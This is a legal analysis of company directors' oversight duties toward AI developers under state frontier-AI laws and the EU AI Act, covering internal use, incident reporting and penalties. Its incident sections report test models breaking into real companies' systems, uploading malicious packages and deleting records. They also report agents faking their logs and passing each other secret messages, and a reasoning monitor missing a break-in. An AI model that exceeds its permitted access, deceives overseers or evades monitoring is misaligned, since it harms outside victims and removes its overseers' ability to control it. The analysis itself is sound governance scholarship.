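Three of the ten matters in a frontier AI framework concern internal use or unreleased models: decisions to use a model extensively inside the company, catastrophic risk from internal use (including the risk that a model circumvents oversight), and the protection of unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that before a company uses a model extensively, it must explain in the framework why it believes its safeguards are adequate. This goes slightly further than the text of SB 53, which requires only a description of how the developer approaches the review before such use. The statute does not define "extensively", so a developer could reasonably claim that a trial with 50 researchers does not qualify.

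The developer must also send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries. Under the New York State Senate bill, the regulator must agree to a different schedule.

A company that tried to avoid this duty by never assessing the risk from internal use would probably violate its own framework, which has to describe how the company assesses that risk.

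The public can't see these summaries, because both states exempt them from their public records laws. Shareholders might still obtain copies by inspecting the company's records. New York's regulator can share the summaries with other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue for penalties. California's statute has no similar provision for internal-use summaries.

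The summaries are the clearest link between internal use and directors' oversight duty. A developer that fails to send one has broken the law, even if the model is still secret and has harmed nobody. The board therefore needs a way to know whether the developer is doing the assessments and sending the summaries.

### What a developer can do without telling the public

Only deployment triggers a transparency report, so the public may never learn that an unreleased model exists. Giving a model to outside experts mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

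The laws also don't require a developer to stop using an unsafe model. A developer can review its safeguards, conclude that they are inadequate and keep using the model, as long as it hasn't promised otherwise in its framework and doesn't mislead anyone. California officials have proposed emergency shutdown powers and a cap on self-improving AI, but neither is law yet.

These gaps matter most when a company uses AI to develop new AI models. Suppose a large developer uses its released model, A, to write code and design experiments for a successor, B.

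| Stage | What the state laws require | What they do not require |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use A to help build B | Follow the framework's rules on internal use and oversight of A; send summaries of any internal-use risk assessments | A public account of how much of the work A is doing |
| B is in training | Follow any promises about testing during training; protect B's weights as promised | A transparency report on B |
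| Staff start using B | Review B's risks and safeguards, as the framework describes, when deciding on extensive use; send summaries of any assessments | A transparency report on B, or a halt if the safeguards are inadequate |
| Outside experts evaluate B | The same as for internal use | A transparency report on B |
| The company releases B | Publish a transparency report, including summaries of the risk assessments and their results | Government approval |
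| The company keeps B and uses it to build C | Apply the framework to B's internal use; send summaries of any assessments | A transparency report on B, ever |

The ban on misleading statements and New York's disclosure-statement requirement apply at every stage.

If model A introduces a hidden flaw into model B and B later escapes, a resulting disaster can count as a risk from the company's use of A, because the definition covers any use of a frontier model that materially contributes to the harm. But A has to be a frontier model, so a small, specialized model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside these duties, even if it does most of the company's research.

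The last row of the table is the most worrying because a developer whose best model speeds up its research has a good reason to keep that model to itself. The public would then know less about the developer's most important model than about its others. Ziosi also says that California still has to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

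Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed roughly 15 employees.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of the speedup is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be weak evidence of progress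 on messier work.

Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

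Even a doubling would imply a much larger change in how the company works, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods in turn depend on researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these two equal weight, tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own estimate, which allows for a range of assumptions and for good ideas getting harder to find, is about ten times as much labor, but it is very uncertain.

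If this is even roughly right, the work Anthropic's staff must check may have grown much faster than the number of people available to check it. Directors should care about this more than about the headline figure.

### Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" two years of normal progress in one year. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

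On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not on the behavior of its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. This is compatible with the statement to investors, which was about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

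Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier. Anthropic said in its August risk report that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2." METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97, so a director who heard only "less than 2" would not have known how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

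Meeting the threshold does not break any law, because the policy is voluntary and separate from the company's SB 53 framework. The policy's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for insider threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves." Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

But the board now has a great deal of information. In the filing, Anthropic warns that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its models do more of the work, and that people may struggle to understand or control those processes. It also admits that it has sometimes recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. Federal law requires a majority of directors to sign such a registration statement, so they would find it very hard to argue later that nobody had told them about these risks.

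Other facts support this. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

Directors could still defend improving models at full speed. METR thought the risk from the July models was low, and no statute limits how fast a company may improve its models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. This makes the risk almost certainly mission-critical, so the board should monitor it directly, but it also makes the decision to continue look like a central business choice, which courts usually leave to directors.

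### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The state laws explicitly mention internal use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act, which does not mention it, covers models that a company uses only internally.

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other software so that people can use it. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models "on the market" in the EU. For AI systems, it also covers companies that put them into service, which includes supplying them "for own use in the Union."

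Pistillo thinks the best argument for coverage combines these two rules. A developer usually gives its staff a model built into a system, such as a coding agent. If employees in its Paris office use the agent, the company has arguably put that system into service in the EU. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model inside such a system counts as on the market. The European Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

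There are several arguments that the Act does not cover models used only internally. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not placed it on any market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97 also says the duties should not apply to "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

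The Act separately exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo argues that this exemption is narrow, because the Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific when it is small in scale and done under controlled conditions. Training a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would probably qualify, but using a powerful model to improve the company's next product would not.

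Pistillo's argument about research is persuasive. A company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is hardly doing science for its own sake, and it would also struggle to argue that the work isn't essential to its products. His argument about systems is weaker because it relies on a recital, which can help courts interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them. He himself rejects a broad reading of the research exemption partly for that reason.

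Whether the Act covers internal use could also depend on location. An American developer could try to stay outside the Act by keeping both the model and its output away from European staff. The dispute matters less for models the company plans to sell in the EU, because the duties for the most capable models cover their whole life cycle, including development before release.

### Whether building AI without monitoring it is bad faith

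Stanford Law School's post *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) makes the boldest argument about internal use. It argues that boards already risk liability under the oversight duty if their companies use AI that makes lasting changes to the way it improves itself, gets better at doing so with each cycle, and does this with little human review.

According to the post, these systems often become ungovernable because of design choices, though people wrongly blame their complexity. For example, someone may switch off permanent logs to make the system faster, or let a model deploy its own code without human approval. After enough cycles, nobody can reconstruct why the system behaves as it does, so management has nothing to audit or report to the board.

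Good monitoring takes a lot of money, computing power and expert time, so the post calls leaving it out "a rational economic decision to forgo a costly function." Because that decision is deliberate, the post concludes that shareholders have a realistic way to argue bad faith.

A deliberate decision not to keep logs is not necessarily disloyal. Companies routinely choose not to spend money, and the business judgment rule exists largely to protect such choices. Directors act in bad faith when they knowingly disregard a duty, and saving money on logs does not by itself show that they did. If an engineer rather than the board switched off the logs to save computing power, shareholders would still have to connect that choice to the board.

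The argument is much stronger when the directors have a duty to monitor the system. Suppose a developer promises in its legal framework that a human will approve every change a model makes to the code for training its successor, and that the company will keep permanent logs. The logs slow training by 10 percent, so management proposes to switch them off. The head of safety tells the board that this would violate the framework and that nobody could tell what the model had changed. If the directors approve the plan anyway, without first amending the framework, they have knowingly allowed the company to break the law.

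If the framework promised only "appropriate oversight" and the directors decided after a serious discussion that weekly spot checks were enough, a shareholder lawsuit against them would probably fail, however bad the decision was.

The post accepts most of these limits. It says that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as mission-critical, and that breaking SB 53 would be only one factor in a case against directors. It also says that a board would have a bad faith problem if it heard its lawyers' advice about SB 53 and ignored it, but not if the lawyers never explained the law.

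That distinction could give executives a reason to tell the board as little as possible. But officers owe the oversight duty too, and an officer who hides a serious warning to protect the directors risks personal liability. Directors who arrange never to hear about such problems also risk a reporting-system claim.

The post advises a company's top lawyer to present self-improving AI to the board as a compliance and safety matter rather than a business risk. This is good advice for a large frontier developer, because SB 53 covers its internal use of its frontier models. For other companies, it mostly just changes what the risk is called. The post gives the example of a logistics company whose software rewrites its own scheduling code overnight, but no frontier AI statute applies to that company.

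Anthropic does not clearly meet the post's definition of self-improving AI, because people still supervise the work. 杨 (2026) says in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese trade press report, that Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. The company is considering a policy change to preserve human control, according to the report. SB 53 would enforce such a limit only if Anthropic put it into its legal framework.

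## Whether incident reports put directors on notice

In 2026, AI models that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were testing broke into computer systems belonging to other organizations. None of the incidents appears to have injured anyone. But if a later model does serious harm, shareholders will argue that these incidents were red flags that the directors ignored. The state laws could help them prove it, because a developer that reports an incident creates a dated record of what it knew.

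### What a red-flag claim needs

In a red-flag claim, shareholders must describe specific facts in their complaint that show three things:

1. A warning reached the directors.
2. The warning pointed clearly to lawbreaking or serious damage to the company, and it was closely related to the harm that followed.
3. The directors consciously failed to respond.

In the McDonald's case, the shareholders had identified red flags of sexual harassment and plausibly alleged that the head of human resources knew about them, so the Delaware Court of Chancery considered whether that officer had ignored them in bad faith. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a law firm's summary of a more recent case, adds that the warning must be closely linked to the harm.

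The link between earlier warnings and later harm is often hard to show. NiSource, a gas company, had repeatedly violated pipeline safety laws before a series of explosions in Massachusetts. In *City of Detroit Police Fire Ret. Sys. v. Hamrock* (2022), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge thought the shareholders' red-flag claim had "more heft" than their other arguments, but still rejected it. The warnings were too general, or had too little to do with the causes of the explosions, for a reasonable person to foresee what would happen.

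Boeing's directors won a similar case in August 2026. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet, because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and never put them back. Shareholders alleged that the board had ignored dozens of red flags about suppliers, inexperienced workers and poor quality control. The judge, Morgan Zurn, had let the case over the 737 MAX crashes proceed in 2021, but she dismissed this one. According to *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026), the complaint contained 95 pages of allegations about routine reports to the board. Zurn took those reports as evidence that the directors had been doing their job. The board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

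Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm represented Boeing, report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that Zurn accepted the company's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." She considered the warnings "yellow flags" at most. This should reassure an AI developer's directors that asking for detailed reports about model misbehavior will not by itself make them liable.

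Shareholders' lawsuits fare better when the warning is specific and the board responds badly. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a ruling that directors and senior officers can be liable for failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct. A slow response can also expose directors to liability. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (2025) reports that, in a 2025 case about the bank Regions, the court took a fairly broad view of when a whistleblower's complaint is a red flag and when delay amounts to bad faith. These rulings matter to AI developers because SB 53 sends employees' safety complaints to the directors every quarter.

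### Which incidents a developer must report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
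3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under these laws, a model's deception of its developer is the only kind of incident that must be reported before anyone has been harmed. A developer has no duty to report the theft of a model's weights, however dangerous the model, unless the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe.

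California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate bill, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't safely delay its report by delaying its conclusion. Suppose an engineer finds clear evidence on March 1, 2027 that a model has falsified its logs to hide dangerous activity, and a review committee confirms this on March 10. New York's regulator could say the report was due on March 4. In California it would be due on March 16, or on March 25 if discovery is dated from the committee's confirmation.

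California and New York also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This rule applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. If a model escapes and starts tampering with a hospital's equipment, the rule may therefore not apply until a patient is hurt, unless the model also deceived its developer.

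An incident report can be very short. Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, it includes only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

### The Claude break-ins

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

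All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target's computer and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

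Here is how the incidents compare with the statutory definition:

| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the Claude incidents qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of weights that causes injury | No. Anthropic described no interference with the weights and no injuries. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The known damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion. |
| Loss of control that causes injury | No. Anthropic arguably lost control of the models, but it described no injuries. |
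| Deception of the developer | Probably not. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. |

The only close question is whether the models' behavior counts as deception. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning," meaning they tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When Anthropic later questioned Mythos 5, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. SB 53 requires a deceptive technique that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring. A regulator could call the models' behavior deceptive, but reasoning badly about whether a target is real does not obviously meet that requirement.

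If a model had deceived Anthropic, the exception for evaluations probably would not have excused the company from reporting it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, stating that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the text supports them because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." A test of whether a model can hack a fictional target is not designed to make the model deceive its developer.

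It is less clear whether the incidents demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic considered them more severe than any behavior it had previously reported, but not a new kind of misalignment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent.

Meta disclosed a similar break-in within days of Anthropic's disclosure, and Google later confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

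The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closer to meeting the definition. When Arnold and Llerena analyzed it in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the incident. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like using deception to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the incident did not demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but that argument is harder to make about 700 agents that joined an attack on another company.

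### Whether any developer reported to California

No developer appears to have reported a critical safety incident to California by early December 2026. An official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told legislators on August 10 that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold." METR and Redwood Research had not yet revealed the faked logs, so the state may have judged the incident without the most important evidence. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the break-ins at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

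Both California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so the public can't check them. At the August hearing, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymized and aggregated information. Shareholders may have better access than journalists because they can ask to inspect the company's own records.

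### Red flags that no law requires a developer to report

An incident can be a red flag even if the company has no duty to report it to the state, because a red-flag claim depends on what the directors learned and how they responded. If Blue Bell's directors had known about the listeria in its plants, that would have been a warning whether or not anyone had fallen ill.

The Hugging Face break-in led to a lawsuit even though it was not a reportable incident. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs, in the weeks before the break-in, that its agents had escaped. The allegation resembles a red-flag claim against directors, but the state does not have to prove that any director knew about the signs because it is suing the company.

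Shareholders would have to prove this, and the public evidence doesn't help them much. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. But OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research's review to June 26 through July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report therefore leaves out who at OpenAI understood the warnings and whether anyone told the board, which are the facts shareholders most need.

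At Anthropic, the warning is much easier to identify because the company published it. Suppose the directors had read the September assessment and done nothing. The strength of a red-flag claim would depend on what went wrong next:

- **Another badly configured test lets a model break into a hospital's network.** Shareholders would have a strong claim, because the directors had learned of the same failure in the same kind of test.
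- **A customer's coding agent recklessly deletes a bank's records.** The claim would be weaker. Anthropic had identified recklessness as a cause of the break-ins, but it had also said that such behavior was unlikely in ordinary use, and the directors could say they relied on that.
- **A terrorist uses Claude to design a pathogen.** The break-ins would be almost useless as a red flag, because they involved models exceeding their instructions, not people misusing them.

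Anthropic notified the affected organizations, improved its monitoring, made its test environments more secure and set new requirements for outside partners. It also gave METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation. Under the reasoning in the 2026 Boeing case, a response like this would probably defeat a red-flag claim even if it later proved inadequate.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents was also wrong in an important way. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. A director could reasonably rely on the July account in August, but one who still treated the break-ins as a configuration problem in October was ignoring the company's correction.

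The September assessment also describes a weakness in monitoring that may matter more than the break-ins. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real systems were at risk. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. But a board that relies on software to report misbehavior now knows of a specific way the software can fail, and it should ask whether the company has fixed it.

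### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Warnings can also come from outside the company. Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

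Directors would find it hard to claim they had never heard of this review, since it was public and came from an evaluator that had seen confidential material. But a court might well treat it as only a yellow flag, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and its doubts about the evidence for safety are not evidence of danger. METR's criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is more specific. Together with Anthropic's own finding that some of its monitors would have missed the worst break-in, that criticism would greatly help shareholders suing the directors if a misaligned model later caused harm that better monitoring would have prevented.

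The directors also can't rely for long on METR's agreement that the risk from the July models was low. If it was low mainly because the models weren't capable of catastrophic harm, the risk may rise with each new model. Three weeks after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research.

Directors don't have to accept METR's criticisms. If they discuss the review, hear management's response and decide in good faith that the monitoring is good enough, a court will probably defer to that judgment. They would be in a much worse position if the minutes showed that nobody had raised the review.

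### Whether filing a report helps or hurts the directors

A company's lawyers may worry that an incident report will become shareholders' best evidence against the directors. The report has to explain why the incident qualifies as reportable. If a model has deceived its developer, the company must in effect state that catastrophic risk has materially increased. That statement would be about as clear a red flag as directors could get, and directors who read it and changed nothing would have little defense.

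But hiding the incident would be worse for directors. If they knowingly let the company leave a critical safety incident unreported, they have let it break the law. They would also gain little from secrecy, since engineers' messages and monitoring logs would usually show what the company knew.

An incident report is useful evidence for directors who respond to it properly. Suppose a developer tells California that a model falsified its logs. The board meets two days later, restricts the model's internal use and asks for monthly updates until an outside expert has tested the fix. If the model causes harm anyway, the report helps show that the directors took the warning seriously. Suppose instead that the safety team files the report but never tells the board. Shareholders can't show that the directors ignored a warning they never received, but they can ask why an incident serious enough to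 report to the state did not reach the board. That failure would support a reporting-system claim, although one missed incident would not be enough if the system was otherwise sound.

The narrow definition also lets companies decide whether to disclose most incidents. Arnold and Llerena want the laws to require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and to report other events that reveal unexpected dangers. They object that the current definition makes reporting depend on whether a model was deceptive or catastrophic risk has increased, which a company often can't tell until someone has investigated. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

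Wider reporting would give boards more warnings, but each might carry less weight in court. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had more than 80 losses of control during testing. If OpenAI had filed a report on each, its directors could have argued, as Boeing's did, that not everything can be a red flag. Shareholders would have a good answer if the reports described the same failure repeatedly. Eighty escapes from test environments would look like a pattern, whereas Boeing's directors received updates on many different problems, some of which had nothing to do with the door plug.

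### Oversight suits over AI

As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have filed an oversight suit over AI safety. Shareholders have brought derivative suits over other AI matters, including copyright. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' liability, reports that a shareholder sued Adobe's chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers on April 24 over the company's alleged use of copyrighted works for AI. It also reports that another shareholder filed a similar suit against 14 of Microsoft's directors and officers on June 30.

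Copyright owners had already sued both companies, so the shareholders could point to alleged lawbreaking and a possible loss. The break-ins have not yet caused a comparable loss for any developer's shareholders. That could change if California wins its case against OpenAI. Shareholders could then try to recover the cost from the directors, but they would still have to show that the warnings reached the board.

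## Whether a board may choose to pay the penalty

Anthropic told investors that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, in about eight minutes, and the $3 million that New York can seek for a repeat violation in about 23 minutes. Even if a court counted 100 days of skipped monitoring as 100 violations, California's maximum would be $100 million, or about 13 hours of revenue.

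Obeying the law can cost far more than the penalty. Suppose a new model would bring in a tenth of that revenue, but the company has promised in its frontier AI framework to run a safety test that will delay the release by six weeks. The delay would cost almost $780 million in sales. Delaware law forbids directors to skip the test and pay the penalty to avoid that loss, however small the penalty is.

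### The argument that a penalty is a price

Two American legal scholars, Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, gave the best-known defense of the finance department's reasoning in a 1982 article in the *Michigan Law Review*. They argued that managers may, and should, break business regulations when doing so is profitable, except for violence and other acts that are wrong in themselves.

The idea is that a well-chosen penalty works like a price. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm to others and regulators catch one violator in four. If the penalty is $40 million, a company pays an average of $10 million per violation, which equals the harm. It will then break the rule only if it gains more than others lose.

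Critics reply that legislatures usually mean to forbid the conduct, not to let companies pay to engage in it. The law professor Cynthia Williams argued this at length in a 1998 article on corporate compliance.

Even if one accepts the theory, it fits the state AI laws badly because their penalties bear little relation to the harm. If skipping a safeguard creates a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million, ten times California's maximum penalty for one violation. Victims' lawsuits could make up some of the difference, but only if the victims won and the company could afford to pay.

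### Why Delaware directors may not break the law for profit

Delaware judges have rejected the idea that directors can justify breaking the law because it is profitable. The leading case involved Massey Energy, a coal company with a terrible safety record. In 2008, Massey pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a fire that killed two miners. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had earlier told mine superintendents to ignore anyone who asked them to do anything except "run coal," because "coal pays the bills." He later denied putting profits ahead of safety. In April 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners.

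Massey then agreed to merge with a rival. Shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to block the merger, because the buyer would gain control of their claims against Massey's directors and officers. Strine (2011) refused to block it in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, but thought the claims were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. Directors and officers cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to break the law for profit. If they dislike a law, they can lobby to change it, but in the meantime they must try in good faith to make the company obey it.

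Strine cited *Metro Communication* (2004), an earlier Court of Chancery case about bribes for government permits. The court held that people who manage a company may not run it illegally, even if they believe doing so will be profitable.

A 2012 case about Allergan, the maker of Botox, is closer to the finance department's reasoning. Doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that regulators have not approved, but its manufacturer may not market it for those uses. Shareholders alleged that Allergan's board had approved sales plans that depended on illegal marketing. *Melbourne Municipal Firefighters Pension Trust Fund v. Paul E. Jacobs, et al* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2016) quotes the judge's inference that the board and chief executive had treated regulatory risk as "a cost of doing business." The judge let the case proceed, but the Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

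Directors can also face liability for stopping an illegal practice too slowly. Regions Bank charged overdraft fees to some customers who had enough money in their accounts when they made their purchases. In November 2019, the bank's former deputy general counsel sent it a draft complaint explaining that the fees were illegal. The bank hired a law firm to investigate but did not end the fees until July 2021. A federal regulator found that it had kept charging them while it looked for other revenue to replace them. McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, allowed a claim against the directors to proceed because they might have let the illegal fees continue until the bank could replace the revenue. An AI developer's board would face the same problem if it learned that a required safeguard was missing and delayed adding it until the end of a profitable quarter.

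### What directors could owe

A small penalty does not limit what directors might have to pay. Glasscock (2017) wrote in *Kandell v. Niv* that directors who knowingly cause or permit a violation of positive law act in bad faith and owe the company the "resulting damages." Those damages depend on how much the company lost, and the penalty may be a small part of that.

Regions had to pay customers about $141 million on top of its $50 million civil penalty. The shareholder wants the directors to repay the full $191 million. In the Massey case, the shareholders' expert estimated that the mine disaster had cost the company $900 million to $1.4 billion.

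Suppose an AI developer's directors knowingly release a model without a promised test for biological weapons risk, and California collects a $1 million penalty. A terrorist then uses the model in an attack, and the company pays $600 million to the victims. Shareholders could try to recover the whole $601 million from the directors. They would have to show that skipping the test caused the loss, for example because the test would have revealed a danger the company could have fixed. But if the directors' only violation was to let the company stop sending California its summaries of internal-use risk, the attack would probably have happened anyway, so shareholders could recover little more than the penalty and the company's legal costs.

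A large award may also be hard to collect. Strine warned that even Massey's wealthy directors might be unable to pay a judgment that was large compared with the value of the company. Insurance might not help either, because insurers may refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance also warns directors about this.

None of these decisions calculated damages, so they do not settle whether directors could subtract an illegal plan's profits from the damages they owe. If skipping the test brought in hundreds of millions of dollars in early profits and cost the company only $1 million, the directors would argue that they had done it no harm. A court might well reject that argument, since accepting it would let directors treat the penalty as a price. But shareholders who profited from a violation have little reason to sue over it, so the threat of personal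 liability is weaker when a violation is profitable than when it ends in disaster.

### Proving that the directors knew

Directors are liable for a violation only if they knew about it or deliberately ignored a duty to prevent it. *Kandell* shows how shareholders can sometimes support a claim that directors did either, even if no one warned the board in writing.

FXCM, a currency broker, advertised that its retail customers could never lose more than the money in their accounts. A federal regulation forbade brokers from promising to limit customers' losses. When the euro suddenly fell against the Swiss franc, FXCM had to absorb large losses that its customers would otherwise have owed. Glasscock treated taking that financial risk as a business decision and dismissed most of the claims about it. But he let the shareholder pursue the claim that the directors had knowingly allowed illegal advertising.

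No lawyer or regulator appeared to have warned FXCM's directors that the policy was illegal. Glasscock inferred from the regulation's clarity that they knew it was. The directors also knew how the company advertised, and most had signed annual reports that mentioned the ban. Hunton's *Compliance Failures and the Resulting Risks for Directors* points out that the judge considered the facts highly unusual and thought a more complex law might have changed the result.

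Some duties under the AI laws are about as clear as the one FXCM allegedly broke. If a company promised to run a particular test before every release and did not run it, a director doesn't need a lawyer to see that the company broke its promise. It is much harder to infer that directors knew about a violation if the company promised only "appropriate" testing.

A board that followed the finance department's advice would make the shareholders' task much easier. Before directors can decide that a penalty is worth paying, someone has to tell them that the plan is illegal, what the penalty might be and how much the company would earn. A memo containing those three facts would come close to proving that the directors knowingly broke the law, if they then approved the plan. Shareholders might not obtain the memo, though, because companies can often withhold legal advice and redact the records they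 hand over.

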